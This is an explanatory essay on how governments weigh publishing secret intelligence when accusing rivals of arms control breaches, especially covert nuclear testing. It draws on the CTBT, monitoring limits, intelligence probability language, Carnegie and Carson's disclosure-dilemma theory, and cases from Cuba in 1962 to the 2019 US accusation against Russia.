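# Classified Evidence in Public Accusations of Arms Control Violations

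## What is a compliance accusation, and why is its evidence often secret?

A compliance accusation is a public statement by one government that another has broken an arms control commitment, whether a treaty or only a promise. The accuser often learns of the breach through its intelligence services, and publishing the evidence can expose *sources and methods*, the people, sensors and techniques those services use to collect information. Since 2019, the United States has repeatedly faced this problem when accusing first Russia and then China of secret nuclear tests. A government that accused a rival of secretly training an advanced AI model would face it too.

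Two passages in the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) differ widely in how much of their evidence is public. The department found North Korea in violation of its nuclear safeguards obligations, the rules that let international inspectors account for nuclear material. Part of the case is a uranium enrichment plant. North Korean state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un touring it in September 2024, so anyone can see it. The department also wrote that its earlier reports "have assessed that Russia has conducted supercritical nuclear weapons tests", but it gave no dates, yields or measurements and noted that it might provide more at a higher classification.

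### A treaty that is not in force

The main commitment at issue is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which opened for signature in 1996. Its first article, which Kimball (2019) quotes in *U.S. Questions Russian CTBT Compliance*, forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The ban therefore covers civilian explosions, such as using a nuclear device to dig a harbour, as well as weapon tests.

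Thirty years later the treaty has still not taken legal effect. Tonga's ratification in July 2026 brought the count to 188 signatories and 179 ratifications, according to a release from the treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, reprinted by LiveNews.co.nz as *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026). But the treaty enters into force only when all 44 states on a particular list have ratified, and nine of them have not. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024) lists China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States as having signed but not ratified. The other three, on the list in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, are India, North Korea and Pakistan, which never signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023. The US Senate declined to approve ratification in 1999.

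Under the general law of treaties, a state that has signed the treaty should not defeat its purpose while ratification is pending. But the treaty's short-notice inspections cannot begin until it enters into force.

In the meantime, the nuclear powers rely on voluntary moratoria. The United States has kept one since 1992, and Russia renewed its own in 1996, the year of China's last acknowledged test. According to VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, India and Pakistan have refrained from testing since 1998, and North Korea announced a moratorium in 2018. Israel does not say whether it has nuclear weapons. The last full-scale test by any country was North Korea's in 2017. These promises are easy to withdraw. President Trump said in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, so an accusation of secret testing now directly affects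 whether open testing resumes.

### How small is an explosion?

In *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (Brumfiel, 2026), the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis points out that the treaty does not define an explosion. The usual definition comes from the negotiations and governments' later statements, and it depends on physics.

When a neutron splits an atom of plutonium or uranium, the split releases more neutrons, which may split further atoms. Physicists use *k* for the average number of new splits that each split causes. In a subcritical experiment, *k* is below 1, so each generation of splits is smaller than the last and the chain dies out. In a supercritical experiment, *k* is above 1 and the chain grows without outside help. Over fifty generations, a thousand splits shrink to about five if *k* is 0.9 and grow to more than a hundred thousand if *k* is 1.1.

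The *zero-yield standard* draws the line at this point and rules out every test in which the chain reaction becomes supercritical and keeps itself going. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises the US Congress, takes this definition from a statement that the State Department made in 2019. Neither the treaty nor the US moratorium bars subcritical experiments, in which the chain reaction does not sustain itself. The United States conducts these experiments in underground tunnels, using chemical explosives on weapon components.

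In public statements, the other nuclear powers seem to accept that line. Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that supports the treaty, collected the statements. China's chief negotiator said in March 1996 that the treaty would prohibit any nuclear-weapon test explosion "without any threshold". A Russian deputy foreign minister wrote in 2017 that it prohibits nuclear explosions "whatever the yield". The chief US negotiator told the Senate in 1999 that all five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty had committed themselves to zero yield. Lewis thinks China and Russia may still read the treaty as allowing small chain reactions so long as the blast stays small. The public statements would make that reading hard to defend openly, but they cannot show what instructions weapons scientists follow.

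The standard is legally clear but very hard to police. A chain reaction that runs for only a few generations before the device blows itself apart may release less energy than the chemical explosive that started it. It is still supercritical, so the treaty forbids it. From a distance, though, it looks much like a permitted subcritical experiment, which the same scientists might carry out in the same tunnel.

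Such tests also have limited uses. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies of Sciences, which found that explosions under 100 tons of TNT equivalent could be used for safety tests and to develop simple low-yield weapons, while improving more advanced designs would take between 100 and 1,000 tons. An experiment barely above the critical point would help mainly with safety, checking designers' computer codes, and confirming some of the simplest designs.

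### What the monitoring stations can detect

The CTBTO looks for explosions with the International Monitoring System, a worldwide network that is already operating although the treaty has not entered into force. By July 2026 it had 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337. Seismic stations record shaking in the ground, hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans, infrasound stations detect very low-pitched sound in the air, and radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive traces.

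Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, said in a February 2026 statement quoted by Liang that the system can detect explosions of about 500 tons of TNT equivalent and above. The Hiroshima bomb was around thirty times that size. Floyd's figure is a general one, and the network can detect much smaller explosions at some places. Liang cites a 2020 report by Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which says that records of past explosions at a known test site can serve as templates for detecting new ones there, perhaps down to a few tons or less.

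After a tremor is detected, someone still has to determine what caused it. The Arms Control Association acknowledges in *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that this may be impossible for a suspicious low-yield event, because the data may not distinguish a nuclear explosion from a chemical one or an earthquake. The admission carries some weight because the organisation campaigns for the treaty and has an interest in praising its monitoring.

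A tester can weaken the seismic signal by *decoupling*, which means exploding the device inside a large underground cavity so that less of the shock wave passes into the rock. The National Academies study put the largest recorded reduction in apparent yield at a factor of 70, in a salt dome, and estimated a factor of 20 to 40 in harder rock, where a 200-ton explosion would look like one of 5 to 10 tons.

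Besides the international network, governments use their own monitoring systems, such as satellites and seismic stations, which are called *national technical means*. In the United States, the Air Force Technical Applications Center looks for nuclear explosions. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* describes it as an intelligence entity. Kimball reports that the Trump administration's 2017 budget request called the international data "an important supplement" to US monitoring. As part of efforts to improve that monitoring, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US warheads, set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel on 30 September 2026 to learn how to recognise a decoupled test. NNSA (2026) lists the instruments: accelerometers, seismometers, infrasound, electromagnetic and weather sensors, and samplers for chemicals and radioactive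 tracers.

The best national detection thresholds, unlike the international one, are not public. So when a government alleges a test of a few tons or a few kilograms, its case probably rests largely on national technical means or spying, and outsiders have little data of their own to compare with it.

### What publication gives away

The State Department says it bases its compliance judgements on intelligence, cooperative verification, open sources, diplomatic contacts and information from the accused country. Of these, only intelligence is usually secret. Publishing it does different kinds of damage depending on its form.

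Human sources are the most vulnerable. Suppose twelve people attended the meeting where officials approved a test. A published account of that meeting gives the accused government twelve suspects, and one of them may go to prison or be killed. Even a paraphrase can expose the source if few people knew the fact in it.

An accuser that publishes an intercepted message risks losing the channel it came from. Once officials in the accused state recognise their own words, they know which telephone line or cipher was compromised and can replace it. The accuser then loses everything else it would have learned from that channel, much of which may have had nothing to do with nuclear tests.

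Satellite pictures are usually easier to release. They can still reveal how sharp the camera is and when the satellite passed overhead, which helps the other side time its work or put a roof over it. But commercial satellites now supply images good enough for outsiders to use. Liang mentions the analyst Renny Babiarz, whose study of such imagery let *The New York Times* report new drilling and construction at China's Lop Nur test site in December 2023. A photograph of a tunnel entrance, however, cannot show whether a chain reaction inside the tunnel sustained itself.

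Technical sensors provide the best evidence on that question, but the detail in their data may also lead a government to keep it secret. A seismic trace or a radioactive sample can indicate where the instrument was and how faint a signal it picked up. A tester who knows this can work out how small to make the next explosion, or how large a cavity to set it off in, to avoid detection.

Secrecy also removes details that readers need to judge the evidence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the US intelligence agencies. Its directive *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, with details such as a source's access, motives and possible bias, the age of the information and technical aspects of how it was collected. These same details might identify the source. If an agency removes them to protect an informant, the public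 sees the conclusion but has little means of telling whether it rests on a well-placed witness or a second-hand rumour.

### "Probably", "confidence" and "concern"

What remains is the wording, which follows conventions that ordinary readers can easily miss. The ODNI directive ties expressions of likelihood to ranges of probability:

| Expression | Probability |
|---|---|
| almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
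| very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely, probable, probably | 55–80% |
| very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

"Probably" is therefore weaker than it may sound in a headline, because an analyst who uses it correctly allows a 20 to 45 percent chance that the statement is false. In May 2019, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was "probably" not keeping to the zero-yield standard. "We assess" marks a sentence as a judgement, but it is not on the scale and doesn't indicate how likely the judgement is to be true.

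Confidence is separate from likelihood and describes the basis for a judgement, including the number and quality of sources, the soundness of the reasoning and the analysts' understanding of the subject. After examining a coin carefully, a person can have high confidence that heads has an even chance. An analyst can also think a secret test likely but have low confidence in that view because it rests on a single unverified report. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

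The intelligence agencies learned some of this from their October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which preceded the Iraq war and proved badly wrong. According to the National Intelligence University, the estimate contained confidence language that nobody had explained. Since 2007 the standards have required analysts to explain the basis for their confidence, but in a public accusation that explanation often stays classified.

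A reader also cannot assume that every official "probably" means 55 to 80 percent. The directive applies to the intelligence agencies' analytic products, not to diplomats' speeches, and the agencies themselves seem to follow it loosely. A writer in The Cipher Brief who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalled that only a tiny percentage used the official framework. The same writer defined "quite unlikely" as less than 30 percent, a cut-off that is not on the official scale. This is one practitioner's experience, but it is reason enough to treat the percentages as a guide.

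The State Department's regular *compliance report* to Congress uses different terms. The department prepares it with the agreement of the Director of National Intelligence and after consulting the Pentagon and the Department of Energy. Christopher Ford, a former US arms control official, describes it in *Nuclear Testing and the Noncompliance Report* (2010) as the official position of the US government as a whole. In the report, a "violation" means that the United States has determined that a state acted against a binding agreement. The equivalent for political promises, such as the testing moratoria, is "non-adherence". A "concern" means that the government has reason to suspect a breach, but doubt about the facts or the law has kept it from reaching a determination.

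The 2025 edition applies these grades to the treaty that bans biological weapons. The U.S. Department of State found that Russia is in violation because it maintains an offensive programme, but that China's military research on toxins only "raises concerns". Both entries rest at least partly on information that the public cannot see. The grade therefore reflects how sure the US government is, and a finding of violation may be no easier for an outsider to check than a concern.

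The grades are harder to interpret for nuclear testing. The department dealt with Russia's alleged tests partly under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, a US-Russian agreement in force since 1990 that caps underground tests at 150 kilotons and requires each side to give notice of them. Earlier reports "assessed" that Russia had conducted supercritical tests without notice, but the 2025 edition lists only "compliance concerns". It also expresses concern about both Russia and China under the testing moratoria. The department's definition of a concern implies some doubt, but the department does not specify in the public text whether the doubt is about what happened underground or about what the commitments forbid. The department also reported no new adherence issues on testing "for the unclassified Compliance Report", which leaves open what the secret annexes contain.

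## What does an accuser gain and lose by showing its evidence?

A government may want to expose a rival's cheating without revealing how it found out. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this a *disclosure dilemma* in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020). They find the same problem in nuclear weapons, war crimes trials, trade disputes and foreign investment.

Carnegie and Carson's theory weighs an *incrimination benefit* against an *adaptation cost*. The benefit is what an accuser gains when its evidence improves compliance, for instance because other governments join in sanctions and the violator backs down. The cost is the harm done when the accused or anyone else learns from the evidence and changes their behaviour. In one of their examples, a government publishes satellite photographs of a country's concealed nuclear site, and a different country then moves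 its own work underground. The accuser may win its case against the first country but no longer be able to monitor the second country's work.

Showing evidence can weaken the accuser's case. During the Yugoslav wars of the 1990s, Germany released drone photographs that alerted Serbian leaders and allowed them to return to the mass graves and scatter the evidence.

An accuser faces a dilemma only if it has something to gain and something to lose by showing its evidence. A government that is allied with the violator, or that privately dislikes the rule, can stay silent without giving up anything it wants. If nobody can use the evidence to do harm, the government can publish it. Carnegie and Carson, in a 2018 draft of the book's theory chapter, mention a country that learns a satellite is watching its nuclear site but cannot afford to rebuild underground. The accuser also loses little if the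 other side already knows about the collection method or will soon learn of it anyway. North Korea's enrichment plant is an easy case of this kind, since the country's own state media had shown it to the world.

### Cuba, 1962 and 1963

In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba, and the Kennedy administration had to decide how much of this evidence to show. According to a memorandum in the CIA's *Part III The Aftermath*, a collection of the agency's records of the crisis, a meeting on 23 October left the disclosure of photographs to the Director's discretion. He sent two officials to New York to help Adlai Stevenson, the US ambassador to the United Nations, who displayed enlarged pictures in the Security Council on 25 October. Incriminating the Soviet Union in public brought large benefits. Carnegie and Carson write that publicity greatly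 strengthened Kennedy's support at home, showed that the Soviet Union had broken a pledge not to put offensive weapons in the Americas, and encouraged united pressure on Moscow.

The administration released much more in February 1963, after the missiles had gone. Some in Congress feared that the Soviets had left weapons behind. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *DIA's TV broadcast on Soviet missiles in Cuba* (2015) says that John Hughes, an official, gave a House subcommittee a classified briefing on the morning of 6 February. The briefing went so well that Kennedy had the photographs declassified, and Hughes presented them on national television later that day, covering the missiles from their discovery to their removal. The historian David Coleman, in *Robert McNamara's Special Briefing on Cuba*, calls the detail unprecedented and attributes the broadcast to growing criticism in Congress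 of how open the administration had been.

The CIA was assessing the damage from the disclosures within weeks. Carnegie and Carson quote a complaint in an internal memo of 13 March 1963 that "US intelligence was goaded into revealing so much about its workings" that the Soviets would know which mistakes to avoid. On 29 March the Director circulated a damage assessment and wrote that the disclosures had impaired the country's ability to collect intelligence. The Soviet Union had known about the spy planes since at least 1960, when it shot one down. Judging by the first memo, the new damage came from revealing the whole process, from taking the pictures to analysing them and using them in policy decisions.

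This is good evidence that officials feared the Soviets would adapt, but weaker evidence of how much they did. Both memos come from an agency that depends on secrecy, and the quoted passages do not identify anything the Soviets did differently. Both memos were also written after the television broadcast, so they can't be used to distinguish the harm from confronting Moscow in October from the harm from answering Congress in February.

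### Why not leave out the sensitive parts?

An accuser could try to avoid the dilemma by publishing its conclusion and removing whatever might expose sources and methods. Intelligence officers call this scrubbing. Carnegie and Carson think it usually fails, partly because the sensitive details are often the useful ones. Peacekeepers who are told only that one side broke a ceasefire have too little information to check the claim or gather more evidence.

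Removing details from intelligence before sharing it makes the accuser harder to believe. An accuser nearly always has a stake in the outcome, and listeners who know that may need the details to be persuaded. A similar problem arose in a trade dispute over shipbuilding, when South Korea refused to give the European Union its firms' input costs, saying that disclosure would hurt them against competitors. The EU could not tell whether South Korea was protecting trade secrets or hiding proof that it had broken the rules. Governments that withhold intelligence invite the same suspicion, even when their reasons are honest.

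Showing the evidence only to close allies is of limited help, because the governments an accuser has to persuade are often ones it does not trust with the evidence. On the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, the United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence but need the votes of Ghana and Estonia. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) prefer giving the evidence to an international organisation that can keep it secret, and they apply this idea to nuclear intelligence and the IAEA.

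The case against scrubbing evidence is strongest when the accuser publishes only its conclusion. But an accuser can release the date, place and approximate size of an explosion without revealing which sensor or informant supplied them. A seismologist in a third state can then check her own country's records for that day, which she cannot do if the accuser says only that a rival has been testing.

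### A rule for how much to publish

A simple rule shows when this middle course makes sense. It is only an illustration, and neither the rule nor its numbers come from Carnegie and Carson. The accuser should publish if

Δp × V > C

where Δp is the rise in the chance that other governments act, V is the value of that action to the accuser, and C is the adaptation cost.

Suppose a government has detected a small underground nuclear test and wants other governments to join it in sanctions. It values their joining at 100 units and thinks there is a 10 percent chance they will join even if it says nothing.

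| What it publishes | Chance that others act | Gain over silence | Adaptation cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare claim that a test took place | 15% | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Derived facts: date, place, rough yield | 35% | 25 | 8 | 17 |
| Raw evidence: seismic traces, intercepts | 50% | 40 | 30 | 10 |

All three kinds of disclosure are better for the accuser than silence, so the accuser should choose the one with the largest net gain, which is disclosing the derived facts. Moving from the bare claim to the derived facts adds 20 units of gain and 7 of loss. Disclosing the raw evidence as well adds another 15 units of gain but 22 more of loss.

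The best choice depends on how much the sanctions are worth to the accuser. If the other numbers in the table stay the same, silence is best when the sanctions are worth less than 20 units, the bare claim is best between 20 and 35, and releasing the derived facts is best from 35 to about 147. Above that, the accuser should publish everything. The Kennedy administration may have judged the stakes to be roughly this high during the missile crisis of October 1962.

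The derived facts can lose their advantage in two ways. First, they may reveal almost as much as the raw data. If only one secret sensor could have detected such a small explosion, the date and yield reveal that the sensor exists and how well it works. If the loss from adaptation is 25 instead of 8, the derived facts bring no net gain, and the accuser does better to publish everything. Second, they may fail to persuade. If they raise the chance of action by only 10 points, their net gain falls to 2, which is less than the bare claim's. Carnegie and Carson, in criticizing scrubbing, are in effect arguing that this second problem is common. Whether it arises probably depends on whether outsiders have their own records to compare with the published facts.

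A government that first makes an accusation without evidence can publish evidence later, but it cannot take back an intercept it has published. If it is unsure how much the accused state would adapt to a disclosure, it therefore has some reason to release less at first and see how others respond. But a weak first statement may create lasting doubts that stronger evidence would have prevented.

### When publicity weakens the rule

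Other governments that see the evidence might break the rule themselves instead of acting against the violator. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) that this gives a government a reason to stay silent even when it could publish its evidence without risk to sources and methods.

They describe two ways that revealing violations can encourage more of them. The first is pessimism, where a government that discovers violations are common may conclude that others care less about the rule than it had thought, and that breaking it would bring less disgrace. This idea comes from sociological research, which has found that people tend to underestimate how often others break rules when violations are hard to see, and that this helps keep them in line. The second is threat, where a government that learns its neighbour is building a nuclear weapon may want one for protection,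 however well everyone else behaves. Pessimism can therefore spread to distant countries, while the sense of threat mainly affects those in danger.

The article models this as a game with three players. The enforcer is a state that wants the rule kept and has better intelligence than others. Whether the violator breaks the rule depends on how much it would gain. The onlooker cannot see what the violator does unless the enforcer reveals it.

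The game runs as follows:

1. The violator decides whether to break the rule.
2. If it does, the enforcer sees this and learns whether it can impose a heavy punishment or only a light one.
3. The enforcer publishes the violation or hides it.
4. If the enforcer publishes, the violator either returns to compliance and is forgiven, or carries on and takes the punishment.
5. The onlooker decides whether to break the rule too.

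Suppose the enforcer's payoff is 10 for each of the other two states that ends up keeping the rule, minus 1 if the enforcer covers up a violation. Suppose also that the onlooker keeps the rule as long as it hears nothing.

| Situation | Payoff if the enforcer publishes | Payoff if it hides the violation |
|---|---|---|
| Violator would back down | 20 | 9 |
| Violator would carry on, onlooker would still comply | 10 | 9 |
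| Violator would carry on, onlooker would follow | 0 | 9 |

In the model, the enforcer hides a violation only when it cannot reverse it and exposure would lead the onlooker to violate too. In the middle row, publishing gives the enforcer a higher payoff than silence only because a cover-up slightly lowers its payoff. The model leaves out the intelligence the enforcer loses when violators adapt to what it publishes. If that loss lowered the payoff from publishing by 2 units, to 8, the enforcer would do better to stay silent in that row too. Carnegie and Carson's two theories together therefore predict more secrecy than either does alone.

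Silence works only if the onlooker does not assume the worst. In the model, the onlooker hears nothing in two situations: the violator behaved, or it cheated and the enforcer was too weak to stop it. Let *p* be the chance that the violator is the kind of state that gains little from cheating, and *q* the chance that the enforcer can punish heavily. Write *g* for what the onlooker gains by keeping the rule if the violator behaved, and *l* for what it loses by keeping the rule if the violator cheated. In this notation, the article's condition for the onlooker to keep the rule is

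p × g > (1 − p) × (1 − q) × l

If *g* is 4 and *l* is 6, then with *p* at 0.7 and *q* at 0.5, the left side is 2.8 and the right side is 0.9, so the onlooker complies. If the onlooker trusts the violator less and thinks the enforcer is weaker, with *p* at 0.3 and *q* at 0.2, the left side is 1.2 and the right side is about 3.4, so it breaks the rule even without hearing an accusation.

Carnegie and Carson accept that hiding violations can weaken a rule, because states that know the enforcer sometimes keeps quiet have reason to suspect unreported cheating. The United States hid what it knew of Iraq's nuclear programme in the 1980s, and other governments learned how advanced it was only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then gained stronger powers, and Carnegie and Carson think it plausible that fear of further concealment was part of the reason.

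### Thirteen nuclear programmes

To test the model, Carnegie and Carson examined 13 cases in which a state secretly pursued nuclear weapons after the late 1960s, when the norm against their spread took shape. They used declassified US documents to judge whether American officials expected the state to back down and whether those officials feared that other states would follow it. The United States hid the programmes of Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan, and pre-1990 Iraq, and publicised the other eight. Carnegie and Carson find all 13 cases consistent with the model, with some reservations about Pakistan.

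Israel's nuclear program is the clearest case of hiding evidence. By 1969 the United States had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon and would not give it up. Officials feared that if this became public knowledge, Egypt and Syria would seek Soviet nuclear protection and distant countries would be less willing to sign the new Non-Proliferation Treaty. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself." That September, President Nixon and Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, agreed to keep the arsenal secret. *The New York Times* reported on it in 1970, but officials had expected leaks and hoped that leaving some doubt would be enough.

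American officials also thought that pressure on Brazil would fail, but they were less worried that other countries might follow its example. Argentina was the most likely to do so, and it had been holding nuclear talks with Brazil on and off since 1967. So the United States exposed Brazil's programme. American officials expected pressure to work on South Korea, however, because it relied on the United States for military protection and loans. In 1975 they quietly warned possible suppliers and leaked the story to newspapers, and South Korea suspended its weapons programme in December 1976.

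Some of the best evidence for the paper's model comes from general assessments that officials never meant to publish. A 1975 CIA study argued that if new nuclear states kept their status ambiguous, others "would react to the suspicion rather than the demonstrated certainty", which is close to the model's reasoning. The paper also considers whether the United States was just protecting its friends. However, it hid the programmes of Iraq and India, which were not allies, and publicised that of South Korea, which was.

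The authors use "publicised" broadly, to cover private talks with other governments and international organisations as well as public statements and authorised leaks. Their results are therefore better evidence of whether the United States shared its intelligence at all than of when it will accuse a rival in public.

### Pakistan, 1978 and 1979

It can be hard to tell why a government kept quiet. In 1978, American officials discovered that Pakistan was secretly buying equipment to enrich uranium. Carnegie and Carson present the case in their draft chapter as an example of the disclosure dilemma, but in their article as a violation hidden for fear of how others would react.

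Declassified records support both readings. The National Security Archive, a research centre in Washington, published them in *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010). In November 1978, the CIA worried that a diplomatic protest would compromise its sources by helping Pakistan work out how much American intelligence knew. A week later, intelligence analysts warned in a report that India's own interest in nuclear weapons could grow substantially if it learned of Pakistan's programme.

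The records also point to a third motive. US law required the government to cut off aid to a country that imported enrichment technology without international safeguards. After a revolution in Iran and a communist coup in Afghanistan, officials wanted to stay on good terms with Pakistan. In March 1979, the State Department's legal adviser concluded that the law applied but recommended not telling Pakistan right away, to allow time for a strategy. Carnegie and Carson call the case "overdetermined" in their article, meaning that it had more than one sufficient cause, so it can't show which one kept the United States quiet.

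The silence did not last either. According to the National Security Archive, the US ambassador later recalled showing satellite photographs of the enrichment plant to Pakistan's ruler, General Zia, in January 1979. This revealed the evidence to the government best able to adapt to it. Zia called the information ridiculous and offered to let American experts visit, but his foreign ministry then refused to admit them.

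In April the United States announced that it was suspending aid because of the nuclear programme. Two American officials later briefed the head of the IAEA, using photographs that one of them, Robert Gallucci, had taken near the plant after driving there. When guards challenged him, he had told them he was on a picnic. Showing pictures like these did little to help the accused state hide its activities, since the guards already knew he had been there.

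The IAEA's head was "deeply shocked" by the briefing, but he had no power to stop the programme. An American envoy toured Western Europe in November 1979 to ask for a tougher line but found little enthusiasm. The French felt they had done enough by cancelling the sale of a plant for extracting plutonium, and the British thought the solution lay with India. Δp in the decision rule was small because these governments had other priorities, and better evidence would probably not have raised it much.

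These exchanges also make the case hard to classify. The article's definition of publicity includes talks with other governments and the IAEA, so Pakistan's programme looks hidden in 1978 and publicised by mid-1979. The authors were coding the overall strategy, but with only 13 cases, one doubtful classification can affect the findings.

### How far the theory reaches

The disclosure dilemma explains well why a government might keep evidence from an audience it badly wants to persuade. It is harder to test, because an observer can explain almost any silence by supposing that disclosure would have greatly helped violators evade detection. Internal documents written before the decision, such as the one recording the CIA's worry about its sources in Pakistan, are the best way to check that supposition, but those about recent accusations are still secret.

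The book draws on several fields, but the evidence for the 2018 model comes entirely from how the United States handled nuclear proliferation. Carnegie and Carson left out Yugoslavia because key documents remain classified, and Iran because its case was still open. They also rely on American officials' judgements of the two conditions they test, whether the violator would back down and whether others would follow. An official who warned of a regional arms race in a memo may have feared one, or may have wanted a respectable reason to protect a friendly state.

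Both works also set aside domestic motives for disclosure. The draft chapter considers domestic politics only where it affects compliance, and assumes that a leader who would win support at home by publishing faces no dilemma. This simplifies the theory but leaves out much of what happened in February 1963. The missiles had left Cuba by then, and the administration released its photographs largely to satisfy Congress and the public. A government may therefore release evidence for political gain at home even when doing so helps adversaries adapt, so an outsider cannot infer from the release that it did little harm.

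The accusations about nuclear testing are also hard to explain with the model. The United States has little power to make Russia or China stop, and proof of their tests might encourage other countries to resume their own. If American officials saw it that way, the model predicts that they would have hidden the violations, yet they accused both countries in public. They may have thought other states were unlikely to follow, or cared more about the audience at home. Some of them may also have no longer wanted the rule kept, since an enforcer that would like to test again has little reason to hide a rival's tests.

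The model also leaves out accusations made without proof, because it assumes that the enforcer must show evidence to change the onlooker's mind. An accusation without proof leaves other governments suspicious but unsure. If the CIA's 1975 study was right that suspicion does less damage than certainty, such an accusation may weaken the test ban less than proof would, but it also gives other governments less reason to act against the violator.

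## What did the United States say about Russian testing in 2019, and what did it withhold?

In August 1997, less than a year after both countries had signed the test ban, American officials first suspected Russia of breaking it. They told reporters that an explosion might have taken place near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its nuclear test site. Scientists in other countries could show that the officials were wrong, because the suspicion rested on a single tremor that several countries' seismic stations had recorded. When the United States accused Russia in 2019, outsiders had no comparable evidence to examine.

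### The false alarm of 1997

About an hour after the tremor on 16 August, computers at an international data centre in Virginia placed it at sea, more than 60 miles from Novaya Zemlya, according to *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* (Smith, 1997). But the CIA had satellite photographs of the test site showing equipment going into the ground and cables leading to nearby buildings. One analyst called the activity "a dead ringer" for preparations for earlier tests.

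On 18 August, a committee of government specialists sent policymakers a secret alert that Russia had probably conducted a nuclear test. The committee had disregarded signals from the Russian and Swedish stations, which it considered badly calibrated, and concluded that the tremor was probably at sea but could have been at the test site. The alert left out this uncertainty about the location. It also listed the coordinates of an old nuclear test, an error that officials could not explain. The State Department summoned the Russian ambassador to complain.

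The National Security Council, which coordinates policy for the president, prepared a statement in case the story leaked. The statement referred to "a seismic event with explosive characteristics" near the test site. The government released it on 27 August, and the next day *The Washington Times* led with the headline "Russia suspected of nuclear testing". The newspaper cited Pentagon officials as saying there was "high confidence" that the event was a nuclear test of 100 to 1,000 tons. A spokesman for Russia's atomic energy ministry told Kudrik (1997) that the country was keeping to its moratorium.

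The Pentagon already had reason to doubt the story. The seismologist Lynn Sykes reports in *Small Earthquake Near Russian Test Site Leads to U.S. Charges of Cheating* (Sykes, 1997) that, a week before the article appeared, the head of Norway's seismological centre had faxed the Pentagon official whom the newspaper quoted by name. He wrote that the tremor was offshore and at least 100 km from the test site.

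Seismologists used two kinds of wave to check the claim. Compressional waves travel faster than shear waves, so the gap between their arrivals grows with distance. *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event* uses the gap at one station to place the tremor at least 80 km east of the test site. The waves also help to distinguish earthquakes from explosions. An earthquake, in which rock slips along a fault, produces stronger shear waves relative to its compressional waves than an explosion does. At a station in Finland, the shear waves from the 1997 tremor were relatively stronger than those from three earlier nuclear explosions at Novaya Zemlya.

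The tremor's estimated magnitude was also too high. The Scandinavian stations that detect small tremors from the islands tend to record unusually strong waves, because the old rock in between transmits them well. Sykes corrected for this and reduced the magnitude from 3.9 to 3.25. Even if the tremor had been an underground explosion at the test site, its yield would have been only about 50 tons.

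The government backed down slowly. In early September, the committee accepted in a second classified report that the tremor was at sea and unconnected to the activity at the test site. That month the head of the data centre was due to tell a scientific meeting that the tremor was most likely an earthquake, but a defence official cancelled the talk after colleagues objected. As late as mid-October, an NSC official told Smith that the event was "more likely than not explosive in nature".

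On 4 November, the CIA (1997) finally stated that the event "was not nuclear", in a text prepared for answering queries. A panel of experts had reviewed the evidence for the agency's director. The experts still would not say whether the event was an explosion or an earthquake. But the Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997) quotes Sykes as saying there was a strong consensus among seismologists in four countries that it was an earthquake. RFE/RL (1997) reported that Russia had demanded an apology.

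The CIA kept part of its suspicion. The panel agreed with the agency that Russia had carried out experiments related to nuclear weapons at the site in mid-August. Russia told the United States that these involved no nuclear fission, in which case the treaty allowed them. Seismologists could explain the tremor in the sea, but their records could not show what the Russians had been doing on the islands. The 2019 accusation was about activity like that on the islands.

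### Two weeks in 2019

On 29 May 2019, Lt. Gen. Robert Ashley, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), made the accusation about Russian testing at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. It was evidently deliberate, since it was in his prepared remarks and *The Wall Street Journal* had reported it before he spoke, according to Exchange Monitor (2019).

According to host Rebeccah Heinrichs's transcript, *The Arms Control Landscape ft. DIA Lt. Gen. Robert P. Ashley, Jr*, Ashley said that the United States believed Russia "probably is not adhering to the nuclear testing moratorium" in a way consistent with the zero-yield standard. When Heinrichs asked for more, he said he could not go into details. He added that Russia's facilities were set up so they could operate beyond what zero yield would require.

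Michael Gordon of *The Wall Street Journal* noticed the difference between the two statements and asked whether Russia was actually conducting such tests. Ashley answered that it had the capability, and gave the same answer when Gordon asked again. Gordon then asked whether the explosions were equal to a few pounds of TNT or something larger, and Ashley said he could not quantify that.

Saying that Russia is able to conduct a test is a much weaker charge than saying that it has conducted one. A tunnel that can safely contain a permitted subcritical experiment can probably also contain one that becomes slightly supercritical, so the same might be true of the American tunnels in Nevada. Ashley may have retreated to the weaker charge because the evidence supported nothing stronger, or because he was cleared to read out only one sentence.

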